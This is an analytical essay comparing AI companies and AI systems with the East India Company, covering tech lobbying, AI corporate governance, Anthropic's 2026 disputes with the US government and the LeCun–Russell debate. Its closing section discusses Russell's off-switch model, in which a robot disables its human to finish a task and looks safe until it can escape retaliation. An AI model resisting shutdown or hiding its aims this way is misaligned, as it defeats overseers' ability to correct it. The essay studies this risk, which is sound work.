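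Ukraine is Dalrymple's most important case. After Russian strikes destroyed the country's ground networks in 2022, Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink for drones, artillery correction and communication at the front. Dalrymple writes that Musk declined to enable coverage near Crimea, which reportedly frustrated a naval drone attack, while Utrata writes that Musk disabled access to thwart a counteroffensive. They may be describing different incidents. Suppliers ordinarily can refuse to extend a service, even if the consequences are extraordinary, but one who cuts off a service that soldiers are already using is much closer to the Company, whose allies could not fight without its troops.

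The American examples are more ambiguous. In June 2025 three senior executives, one each from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, became lieutenant colonels in the US Army Reserve. Dalrymple sees this as a sign of executives moving into power. But a lieutenant colonel takes orders, and Palantir, which gets more than 40 per cent of its revenue from the US government, has a lot to lose if the government drops it. Two other contributors to *Oligarchic sovereignty*, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, think the US government is often conscripting technology firms into its rivalry with China. Both processes could be happening at once, since a firm can serve the American state obediently while the Ukrainian state has almost no control over it.

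### Political money

According to Dalrymple, the largest technology firms spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025 and employ about one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. Technology companies and executives gave $35 million towards Donald Trump's $239 million inauguration fund, and Musk spent $290 million on the 2024 elections. Dalrymple says this spending soon brought returns, including an executive order against state regulation of AI and exemptions from tariffs. The timing fits his explanation, but an administration that already disliked regulation might have done much of this without the money.

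A figure for AI money alone is harder to find. Common Dreams cites a count of more than $180 million in spending on the 2026 midterm elections, but this combines AI and cryptocurrency donors with those of AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby. In The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, the Bloomberg columnist Gautam Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. They backed different candidates, and the winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda argues that the spending still works, because every politician now knows the risk of opposing the industry.

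The split also distinguishes AI firms from the Company, which had no English rival after 1709 and lobbied as a single interest. Competing AI firms may cancel out some of each other's influence. Mukunda thinks the rivalry could make matters worse, since the firms would then be fighting both each other and the state for power.

The Company's influence also rested on the stock that many members of Parliament owned, which was a stronger tie than donations. Mukunda says nearly a quarter of the Commons held shares or drew the Company's pay in the 1770s, which is lower than Dalrymple's figure of 40 per cent. A politician can turn on a donor after the election without risking his own savings. The closest modern equivalent would be the technology shares that members of Congress own, but Dalrymple gives no figure for these.

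### Nvidia and Germany

Dalrymple writes that Nvidia, with some 42,000 employees, has a market value of over $5 trillion, roughly the gross domestic product (GDP) of Germany. This compares two different kinds of quantity. Market value is the price investors put, at one moment, on all the profits they expect a firm to make in the future, while GDP is the value of what a country produces in one year.

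Comparing yearly figures gives a very different result. At about $96 billion a quarter, Nvidia would take in about $385 billion a year, or around 8 per cent of the German figure that Dalrymple uses.

Even this overstates Nvidia's size, because GDP counts only value added, which is what a firm sells minus what it buys from other firms. Nvidia designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. If we roughly assume that those purchases come to a quarter of its revenue, its value added is about $290 billion a year, or 6 per cent of Germany's GDP. That would still be extraordinary for one company, since it is roughly the output of Finland. Nvidia is also growing so fast that any yearly figure is soon out of date.

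Dalrymple's essay contains a sounder comparison for the Company. He says the Company spent around £8.5 million a year in Britain, about a quarter of what the British government spent. Even Nvidia's entire worldwide revenue, at $385 billion a year, would be less than 6 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the US government spends annually. By this measure the Company was several times larger in relation to its state, partly because eighteenth-century governments did much less than modern ones.

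Market value still matters, because it is roughly what shareholders, including pension funds, would lose if a government destroyed the firm. This is why the Company's stock protected it in 1772. Nvidia's $5 trillion valuation is therefore some evidence of how much harm removing the firm would do, though it is very little evidence of whether Nvidia is as big as Germany.

The legal scholar Simon Chesterman makes a more careful comparison in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025). He says that the power of today's technology giants rivals the Company's role in the early nineteenth century, but grants that they may lack its economic and military weight. He thinks their cultural and political influence is arguably greater. His claim that the Company controlled half of global trade is hard to accept, though. Dalrymple's figure, three-quarters of the shipping tonnage between Europe and Asia, covers only one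 branch of world trade.

Chesterman's evidence is stronger on research. Stanford's AI Index counted dozens of significant machine-learning models released in 2022, and all but three came from industry. Around 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI now go to industry, up from about 20 per cent two decades ago. A government that wants to regulate these firms needs people who understand the technology, and the firms employ most of them. Chesterman also notes a counterargument, that some authoritarian governments co-opt technology companies and become stronger through them.

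The firms also resemble the Company in how they justify themselves. The historian Joshua Ehrlich compares the Company with Google and Meta because all three have claimed to serve the cause of knowledge while moving into science and education, fields that people had thought of as the state's. He makes the comparison in a conversation published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India as *CASI Deep Dive*.

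### Nabobs

Some writers compare today's billionaires, rather than their firms, with the Company's employees. In late 2025 an article on Talking Points Memo, an American political news site, likened the "tech lords" to the nabobs, Company men who went to India young, made a fortune if they survived, and came home to buy estates and seats in Parliament. Unlike the old nobility, whose wealth was in land, they had cash, and they drove up the price of living like a gentleman. People feared that their money might overwhelm Parliament. The article calls such people "overmighty subjects", private individuals rich enough to threaten the sovereign, which in America is the public.

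The comparison with nabobs suits Musk's political spending, since the $290 million was his own, but it suits the source of the money less well. Nabobs were mostly delegates who enriched themselves through private trade and presents, often against the directors' wishes, whereas Musk and Mark Zuckerberg control the firms that made them rich. Maha Rafi Atal, who introduces *Oligarchic sovereignty*, explains that many technology firms give the founder's shares extra votes. Other shareholders can own most of such a company and still be unable to dismiss him. She also argues that these men use the state where the colonial companies used armies, for example by encouraging the Trump administration to acquire Greenland, where some of them had mining interests.

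The remedy depends on whether the firm or its founder is being compared to the Company. Breaking up a firm would leave its founder's fortune largely intact, and possibly easier to spend. Limits on campaign money, taxes on large fortunes or a ban on special voting shares would constrain the founder more directly.

### Who is the principal without a charter?

The Company's charter named the sovereign who had granted its powers, and its monopoly had to be renewed. Even so, as the Company grew through wars, it stopped treating its sovereign powers as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament and began to claim them as its own by right. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022) traces this change through the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

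An AI firm begins with only a certificate of incorporation, which almost any business can get and which normally has no end date. The state may be its customer or regulator, but has not commissioned it to do anything in particular. *Oligarchic sovereignty* quotes a Pentagon official who, recalling the meetings held after Musk restricted Starlink in 2022, said that officials could not simply hold him in breach of contract. Dalrymple says that charter and Crown at least stood behind the Company's directors, while Musk answers only to a share price and his own convictions.

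Company law usually treats the shareholders as the principal. This is less true where founders hold special voting shares, and OpenAI and Anthropic deliberately rejected the arrangement. They feared that investors would push them to release dangerous products, so they tried to make their boards serve a stated mission instead. But people still have to notice departures from the mission and dismiss those responsible, so the outcome depends on what those people want and are able to do.

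The *Harvard Law Review*'s 2025 chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* examines how this worked out. It starts from a theory by economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but harmful practice, and a bidder offers to buy the company and adopt it. One small shareholder would give up $1,000 to prevent the harm, and the bidder offers her $50 more than her shares are worth. If her decision alone settled the matter, she would refuse. But if it has a one in 10,000 chance of settling it, and she counts only the harm she feels responsible for, she values that harm at ten cents and sells. If enough shareholders do the same, the bidder gets the company, even if every one of them would have preferred that it keep avoiding the practice. Boards expect this, so they adopt the practice first to keep control. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift.

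Their suggested defences take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in some form. The chapter argues that the two companies guarded against the wrong people. AI firms pay for scarce engineers and enormous amounts of computing power partly with a share in future profits. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they gain so much from growth that they press for profit as hard as any investor would.

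The main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The board later said it had acted for the mission. Many employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied its computing. The board took Altman back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. In the terms of the earlier model, the principal had noticed a problem and had the legal right to remove the agent, but *c* turned out to be greater than *d*. The employees may also have had reasons besides money, such as loyalty to Altman or anger at how little the board explained, so the episode does not prove that their shares decided the outcome.

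OpenAI had also capped its investors' returns at up to 100 times their investment. Microsoft had invested $13 billion, so the cap would have affected it only after $1.3 trillion in profit. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose.

Anthropic already had this form, and added a trust whose members were to choose three of its five directors. The trustees elect one another for one-year terms. According to the firm's legal advisers, the company and large, long-standing shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms. The chapter points out that shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the company, but would be unlikely to sue trustees who allowed something unsafe and profitable. The public, whom the trust is meant to benefit, cannot sue at all, which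 is much the same position Bengal's taxpayers were in with the East India Company's directors in London.

### Whether the tools still exist

Dalrymple concludes that governments still have the means to control such firms and lack only the nerve to use them. His strongest modern example is China. Jack Ma, a co-founder of Alibaba, criticised the country's financial regulators in October 2020. Days later, the flotation of his finance company, Ant Group, was cancelled two days before trading was due to begin. The authorities later fined Alibaba $2.75 billion and restructured Ant. For America, Dalrymple cites Meta's agreement to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle a lawsuit by 47 states and other jurisdictions. He also sees signs of a popular reaction in the local opposition that blocked or delayed 75 large data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

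These cases show that a state can hurt a firm, but taking over its work is harder. In 1858 the Crown acquired a working army and administration from the Company. A government that seized an AI company would get its computers and models, but the staff could resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do. The Company's monopoly also had an expiry date, which forced it to bargain with Parliament. Legislators who want to restrain an AI firm have no such deadline and must act first.

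Stanger does not think a stronger state would be enough. In June 2026 President Trump created a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' early access to the most capable models, on the basis of classified tests. Stanger objects that the public cannot see these rules or appeal against them. She is also sceptical of the industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed in July. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board as a precedent, because it received more than $200 million but got no warning when Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking in January 2025.

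She makes four demands instead. Users should have to identify themselves before they can use the most dangerous capabilities. Operators should be able to prove what their machines are running without seeing what users do on them. Local institutions should run many small systems that connect through open standards, so that no one company controls the whole. And people should be able to keep their history when they switch providers, as they can keep a telephone number.

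The last of these directly lowers *c* for the user. The Company would have found it far harder to pressure a ruler of Oudh who could have moved his defence to another supplier. But it helps only if there is a better supplier to move to, and moving a chat history does not remove a choke point in the supply of rockets or chips.

The local AI systems are the least convincing part of Stanger's proposal. She imagines a county historical society with a small AI trained on its own records, which shuts down after three years unless the society's board renews it. She estimates that the full network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years, about 2 per cent of what the industry spends on infrastructure. Such a system sounds useful for researching family history, but most people would presumably keep using the large commercial models for everything else. She says the practices she proposes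 already run at state scale in Taiwan. Her main example there is a panel of 447 citizens who deliberated online about fraudulent advertisements, which is good evidence for public deliberation but little evidence that libraries can run AI systems.

### The firms' power with obedient systems

These arguments would hold even if engineers could make every model do exactly what its developer wanted. Musk could still refuse satellite coverage to an army, billionaires could still spend $29 million on a primary, and a board could still be unable to dismiss its chief executive. Some of the dangers would grow, because a firm with reliable systems needs fewer employees who might refuse an order. Stanger raises this problem with AI agents that run on a customer's own laptop. If the vendor writes the permissions and can revise them, the agent serves the vendor before the customer, and making it more obedient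 to the vendor leaves the customer worse off.

Stanger makes a similar argument about safety testing. A model could pass every test for deception and for help with biological weapons, and the public would still have no say over it and no way to leave. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model from general release and offered it to about 50 vetted partners. Stanger accepts that this may have been responsible but objects that a private firm made the decision alone.

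*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* comes closest to connecting the two readings. It opens with fears of a superintelligent AI escaping control, because a firm that drifts towards profit may neglect the work of preventing this. In that case, the firm's behaviour helps cause the AI's behaviour. But the drift itself comes from shares, salaries and supply contracts, and Hart and Zingales developed their theory with ordinary polluting companies in mind.

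## Anthropic and the United States government in 2026: can the state still command the firm?

Dalrymple thinks governments could still dismantle or restrain technology firms if they had the nerve. In 2026 the United States government was willing to act against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon tried to shut the company out of defence work because it would not lift two limits on military use, and the Commerce Department made it withdraw its newest model for 18 days. The government was much better at stopping Anthropic from supplying its models than at getting it to supply them on the government's terms.

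### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Throughout this period, the usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

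In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause that would allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

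On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Pentagon's new name for the Secretary of Defense), gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

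Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that already depended on them, including the Pentagon, six months to comply. Hegseth also prohibited military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

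If that accusation were true, Anthropic would be a good example of the firm reading. The best evidence for it comes from Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He told the court that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call them for permission whenever they needed to go beyond one of the limits, which would have given the company a say in the middle of an operation. He also cited an unnamed executive who had questioned Claude's use in one operation. But Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the company had no technical means of stopping it.

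The Pentagon's complaint also differs from London's complaints about the East India Company. The Pentagon objected to what Anthropic would not help it do, whereas the Company's servants started wars that the directors had not asked for. A supplier who turns down a job has little power over a customer who can go elsewhere, and Hegseth himself said that he had many other vendors. Leaving still took time, and Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, describes the Pentagon using Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

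### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth made his formal designation on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to fight it in two courts. One statute, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under section 3252 in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that officials had punished the company for criticising them, which violates the First Amendment, and had not given it a chance to respond before the designation. The government's reasons had also changed during the case. Michael initially warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. When it became clear that Anthropic could not do this, the government argued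 instead that it might deliver a "poisoned" new version. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI from any company.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

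The majority did not need to find that Anthropic was hostile. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the judges thought the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company never touched the model again. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency. The agency was apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model and had worked with Anthropic to fix the problem. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought that this statute also required malicious intent.

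The majority worries partly that a model's training might lead it to refuse an order, which is a concern about the system rather than the firm. But in California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. If so, the same concern applies to the rival models that replaced it, and Anthropic stands out mainly for the terms it insisted on.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon on that narrower ground in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty armed forces face when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses of it. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker justification for Hegseth's order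 that military contractors stop using Claude for non-military work. Lin found that Hegseth had no authority to give that order.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

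Anthropic still holds to its two limits and the Pentagon to its rule. The company has lost much of its defence business, and the Pentagon has given up Claude for its main work. Other parts of the government were keener to use Anthropic's models. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency started using Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, in April, a month after the Pentagon called the company an unacceptable threat.

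Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the dispute. Its Nasdaq listing on 19 November raised $81.3 billion, which Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* calls the largest sum any listing has raised. Reports that week valued the company at between about $1.3 trillion and almost $2 trillion. But these figures are weak evidence of how Anthropic would have done under Hegseth's full ban, because Lin had blocked the broadest restrictions since March. Anthropic had told her that those restrictions could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone.

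### Eighteen days without Fable

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its customers, found that some of these safeguards could fail, and the White House learned of this. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality.

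The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which let the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", where a company shares the technology with a foreigner in the United States. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complied but protested that the letter did not specify the security concern. It considered the weakness minor and argued that no frontier developer could release a new model if the government applied the same standard to everybody. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process with clear rules. This is one party's account. According to Cybersecurity News (2026), reviewers at the National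 Security Agency had raised concerns as well as Amazon.

On 30 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, and Fable came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce". Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Researchers usually use that word for getting a model to do what its developers intend, but Lutnick used it for what the government wanted. DW reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

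### Douthat and the on-off switch

Ross Douthat wrote in the *New York Times* on 16 June, while Fable was still off, that the dispute was the start of a new kind of conflict. New Savanna's *Big AI vs. Big Government in the 21st Century* (2026) quotes the column at length. Douthat acknowledges that some of Trump's technology advisers distrust the people who run Anthropic, but he thinks a fight was coming whoever was in charge, because the models could bring more power than governments and firms can share peacefully. He thinks the conflict could end in "nationalization in all but name", in a de facto corporate takeover of the government, or at least in a firm so entangled with the state that the state cannot let it fail. The East India Company was in roughly that last position when Parliament rescued it in 1773.

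The same events can also support the opposite conclusion, that these firms are very unlike the Company. London learned of Plassey long after Clive had put a new Nawab on the throne. Anthropic received a letter on a Friday afternoon and withdrew its best product worldwide within a day. It had no army or territory to fall back on, and American law could easily reach its offices, staff and bank accounts. Even the prestige of these firms depends on governments. In ThePrint's *AI is power-hungry in that other way* (2026), Mukunda describes executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sitting with the G7 leaders almost as equals, but they were there by invitation. He worries that one day the executives could be the ones inviting the leaders.

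The evidence from 2026 favors the second view. But Fable was an easy case. It had been out for less than two weeks, and customers could go back to older Claude models, so the cost of removal (*c* in the earlier model) was low. The Pentagon had been using Claude for longer and gave itself six months to stop. If banks, hospitals and tax offices had been using Fable for three years, the same letter would have been much harder for the Commerce Department to send. Douthat is predicting where the technology is heading, and a quick success in June does not refute that prediction.

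The disputes also left open whether the government could make an unwilling AI firm work for it. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but never did. An order under the act could perhaps override two clauses in a contract. Getting reluctant engineers to train a model for autonomous weapons would be harder, because they could resign or do the work badly.

For people outside the United States, the state's control over the firm is part of the problem. Douthat reads the Fable order as a warning that if the world comes to rely on American models, the American government will control "the on-off switch". A foreign bank that had built its systems on Fable lost access over a dispute it had no part in. The bank's position resembles Bengal's in relation to London and the Company. It would gain nothing from a more obedient Anthropic, which would carry out Washington's orders even faster.

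### The accord and the charter

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic, the company signed an accord at the White House with Trump and five other firms: Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord's main provisions are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee them. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *‘Robust Internal Control’* (2026).

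The charter of 1600 granted the East India Company a valuable monopoly that the Crown could take away. The accord, by contrast, gives the six firms nothing they lacked before. They could build and sell AI models without it and could go on doing so if they broke it, so the government has nothing to take back from a firm that ignores its auditor.

The accord does avoid the worst feature of the charter, because it gives the firms no public power except perhaps the job of policing themselves. The government's real leverage over the signatories comes from export controls and its own purchasing. The government had used both against Anthropic within the previous seven months, so the firms had some reason to take the accord seriously even though it has no legal force.

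### What public ownership would change

The security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders proposed firmer control in August 2026, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They think the market may well reject both companies because a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, the best models perform much alike, and open and Chinese competitors give away models that are only a few months behind. If the two companies fail, Schneier and Sanders want the state to take them over and separate their research from their data centres. The research side would become national laboratories supervised by Congress. The data centres would become something like public water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on prices.

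Schneier and Sanders plan for a situation closer to the Company's near-bankruptcy in 1772 than to the Crown's takeover of India in 1858. Parliament left the shareholders in place in 1772, but they would have the government acquire the business, without a golden parachute for investors or executives. No such crisis has happened so far, and three months after they wrote, investors paid $81.3 billion for shares in Anthropic, although the price fell sharply the next day.

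Under the firm reading, public ownership would let Congress decide which models to build and who may use them, and it would prevent founders from making fortunes from the company to spend on politics. But the company could no longer refuse the government as a private supplier can. If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, Hegseth would not have needed an ultimatum, and only Congress or the courts could have kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Along similar lines, several commenters on Schneier's blog said they did not trust the current administration to run AI for the public good. Others thought private buyers would buy what was left of a failed firm, so taxpayers would not need to. Schneier and Sanders would also put researchers on civil-service pay and let those who object leave, so the laboratories could lose the people who make them valuable.

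Under the system reading, nationalising an AI company would not change what matters most, because its models would keep the same weights (the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves). Schneier and Sanders write that public models could be "aligned to democratic values rather than corporate profits". This assumes that whoever owns a model can choose its aims and reliably train them in. Neither side in the California case disputed that language models can diverge from the goals of the people who trained them, and civil servants would face the same difficulty as Anthropic's engineers.

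Ownership could still help indirectly. Schneier and Sanders want to replace rivalry between companies with scientific cooperation, and to limit training runs according to their costs and benefits to the public. A laboratory that does not have to beat a competitor to market can spend longer testing a model for unintended aims, and can shelve it if the tests go badly. That would address haste, which is a structural risk, but it would not supply a reliable way to find or correct such aims. A government that saw itself in a race with China might also hurry just as much as a company.

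## LeCun's critics, Patel and Harari: AI systems in the Company's place

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, thinks setting acceptable aims for something more capable than a person is an old problem, which societies already handle fairly well through law. Some of his critics have cited the East India Company in reply. Patel has used the Company to warn that AI systems could divide and rule, and Harari has told a much older story about hired soldiers. In these arguments the AI system takes the Company's place, so it matters little whether a firm or a government owns the developer.

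### Corporations as superhuman entities

LeCun set out his claim in September 2019, in a Facebook argument with Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two other prominent AI researchers. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio* reproduces much of it. LeCun wrote that "designing objectives for super-human entities is not a new problem", because societies had done it for millennia through laws on corporations and governments. He appealed to corporate law again in 2023, when arguing on Twitter against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that smarter-than-human AI would probably kill everyone.

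His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Corporations and governments are superhuman entities, since they can do things that no individual could.
2. Societies get them to serve the common good by passing laws that reward some conduct and punish other conduct.
3. AI systems will be easier to direct than corporations, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly, while a law has to work from outside.
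4. Societies can therefore get superhuman AI systems to serve the common good as well.

LeCun views AI systems much as London viewed the Company. In his view, a legislature stands above both corporations and AI systems and can revise their instructions when something goes wrong. He assumes that an AI system's aims are the ones its designers give it, and that AI systems will not take each other's side. If one became a threat, he wrote, people could build another with the same resources and the sole purpose of disabling it.

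Yudkowsky doubts that corporations are superhuman in the way that matters. He said it was not clear that all of Meta's employees together were more brilliant than the mathematician John von Neumann in every respect. His side also cites Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win over a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move. A large group can do far more work than one person, but on a single hard problem it may think no better than its best member. If so, experience with corporations is little guide to controlling a system that out-thinks everybody.

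In the 2019 debate, LeCun acknowledged that using law to correct the aims of corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and he called such failures a more immediate existential threat than AI. Futurism later quoted his complaint that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He feared that a few powerful companies would take control of AI's future. He is therefore close to Dalrymple on applying the analogy to AI companies, although he rejects applying it to AI systems.

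### The East India Company as a counterexample

Daniel Eth, an AI governance researcher, replied to the 2023 exchange that humanity's first encounters with large corporations had not gone well. He gave the example of the East India Company, which he said had raised armies and taken over a large share of the world's people. Another participant in the online discussion added that corporate law came only after many bloody failures.

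That is roughly right about the Company, although Parliament brought it under control with statutes written for that one firm. Britain's general company law, which began with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, was more a response to frauds on investors than to events in Bengal.

The Company alone refutes a general claim that law keeps superhuman entities under control. Some critics thought LeCun was making that claim, or even saying that superhuman AI would pose no risk. But his 2019 claim allows for occasional failures, so one spectacular failure does not refute it. The argument then depends on how bad a failure could be and whether anybody could recover from it.

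Harari raised this problem in a debate with LeCun that the magazine Le Point organised. *Yuval Noah Harari (Sapiens) versus Yann Le Cun (Meta) on artificial intelligence* (Grallet and Pons, 2023) records his view that people learned to run industrial societies by trial and error. He said they survived their errors, which included Nazism, communism and two world wars, only because their technology was too weak to destroy them. He fears that AI might not allow a second attempt. LeCun answered that people could have said the same of earlier technological revolutions, such as printing, which brought religious division to Europe and later the Enlightenment.

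Parliament could restrain the Company by law because the directors and most of the shareholders lived in Britain, and because the British state was much stronger than the Company. When Mir Qasim, the ruler of Bengal, changed the law in his own province by abolishing the tolls in 1763, the Company went to war with him over it. LeCun's argument puts humanity in Parliament's position, but humanity would be in Mir Qasim's position if AI systems became strong enough to defy whoever wrote the rules.

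The Company's history does not show that AI systems will seek power. Its directors wanted dividends and its employees wanted fortunes, which are ordinary human motives. Any reason to expect similar motives in AI systems has to come from outside that history.

### A reason for a machine to resist

In the 2019 debate, Russell described a toy decision problem in which a robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human may switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

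Let *q* be the probability that the human switches the robot off. The robot delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *q* if it ignores its button, and for certain if it presses it. Pressing is therefore the best policy however small *q* is, even though nobody gave the robot a fear of death or a wish to dominate.

Tony Zador, a neuroscientist, objected that people would retaliate. If other people stop the robot with probability *r* after it presses the button, pressing makes sense only if *r* is less than *q*. LeCun objected that any competent designer would add a penalty for harming people. If the coffee is worth 1 and the penalty is *s*, the robot presses only if *q* − *r* is greater than *s*. He thought leaving out the penalty would be like building a car without brakes.

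These objections are compatible with Russell's arithmetic, but he and his opponents disagree about what the numbers would be in practice. The value of *r* is high for a feeble robot and falls as the robot becomes more capable. The penalty protects people only if the designers describe the harm correctly, and Russell thought they often would not. LeCun said that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that it stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that by then Facebook had already given this objective to a system connected to billions of people.

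Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objectives right, while Russell would not accept even the small remaining risk. He pointed out that very powerful corporations often behave legally but immorally, and that a powerful AI system could exploit the same gap between what people asked for and what they wanted. He concluded that no person, company or AI system should have too much power.

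Among legal scholars, Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, argues for a "law-first" approach to setting an AI system's aims. Hadfield, in *Alignment is social*, is more doubtful about written rules, arguing that people cooperate because they share norms and judgements, that a static document cannot replace these, and that AI systems would have to adapt as the norms change. The Calcutta councillors, who collected their presents before signing the covenants that forbade them, are a good example of the problem she describes.

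### How much warning there will be

One commenter on the 2023 exchange thought the real disagreement was over how much warning people would get and how reliably an organisation such as Meta would stop building AI if it could not make it safe. He did not think it was over corporate law or the abstract arguments for risk.

LeCun expects plenty of warning. He compares AI with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts, which engineers improved as accidents happened. In a 2023 reply to the physicist Max Tegmark, he wrote that at worst nobody would work out how to make such systems safe, and then nobody would deploy them. He also proposes a design called *objective-driven AI*, in which a system would plan its actions by checking them against objectives set by its designers. He presented this approach at MIT, according to *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, an online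 discussion.

Russell's robot shows how the warning might never come. While *r* is greater than *q*, the robot leaves its button alone and looks safe. An engineer watching it then cannot tell whether it holds back because the penalty is well chosen or because it would not get away with pressing the button. If the robot becomes more capable and *r* falls below *q*, it presses the button, with no earlier small accident for engineers to learn from. How likely this is depends on whether engineers can examine a system's aims directly or can only observe what it does.

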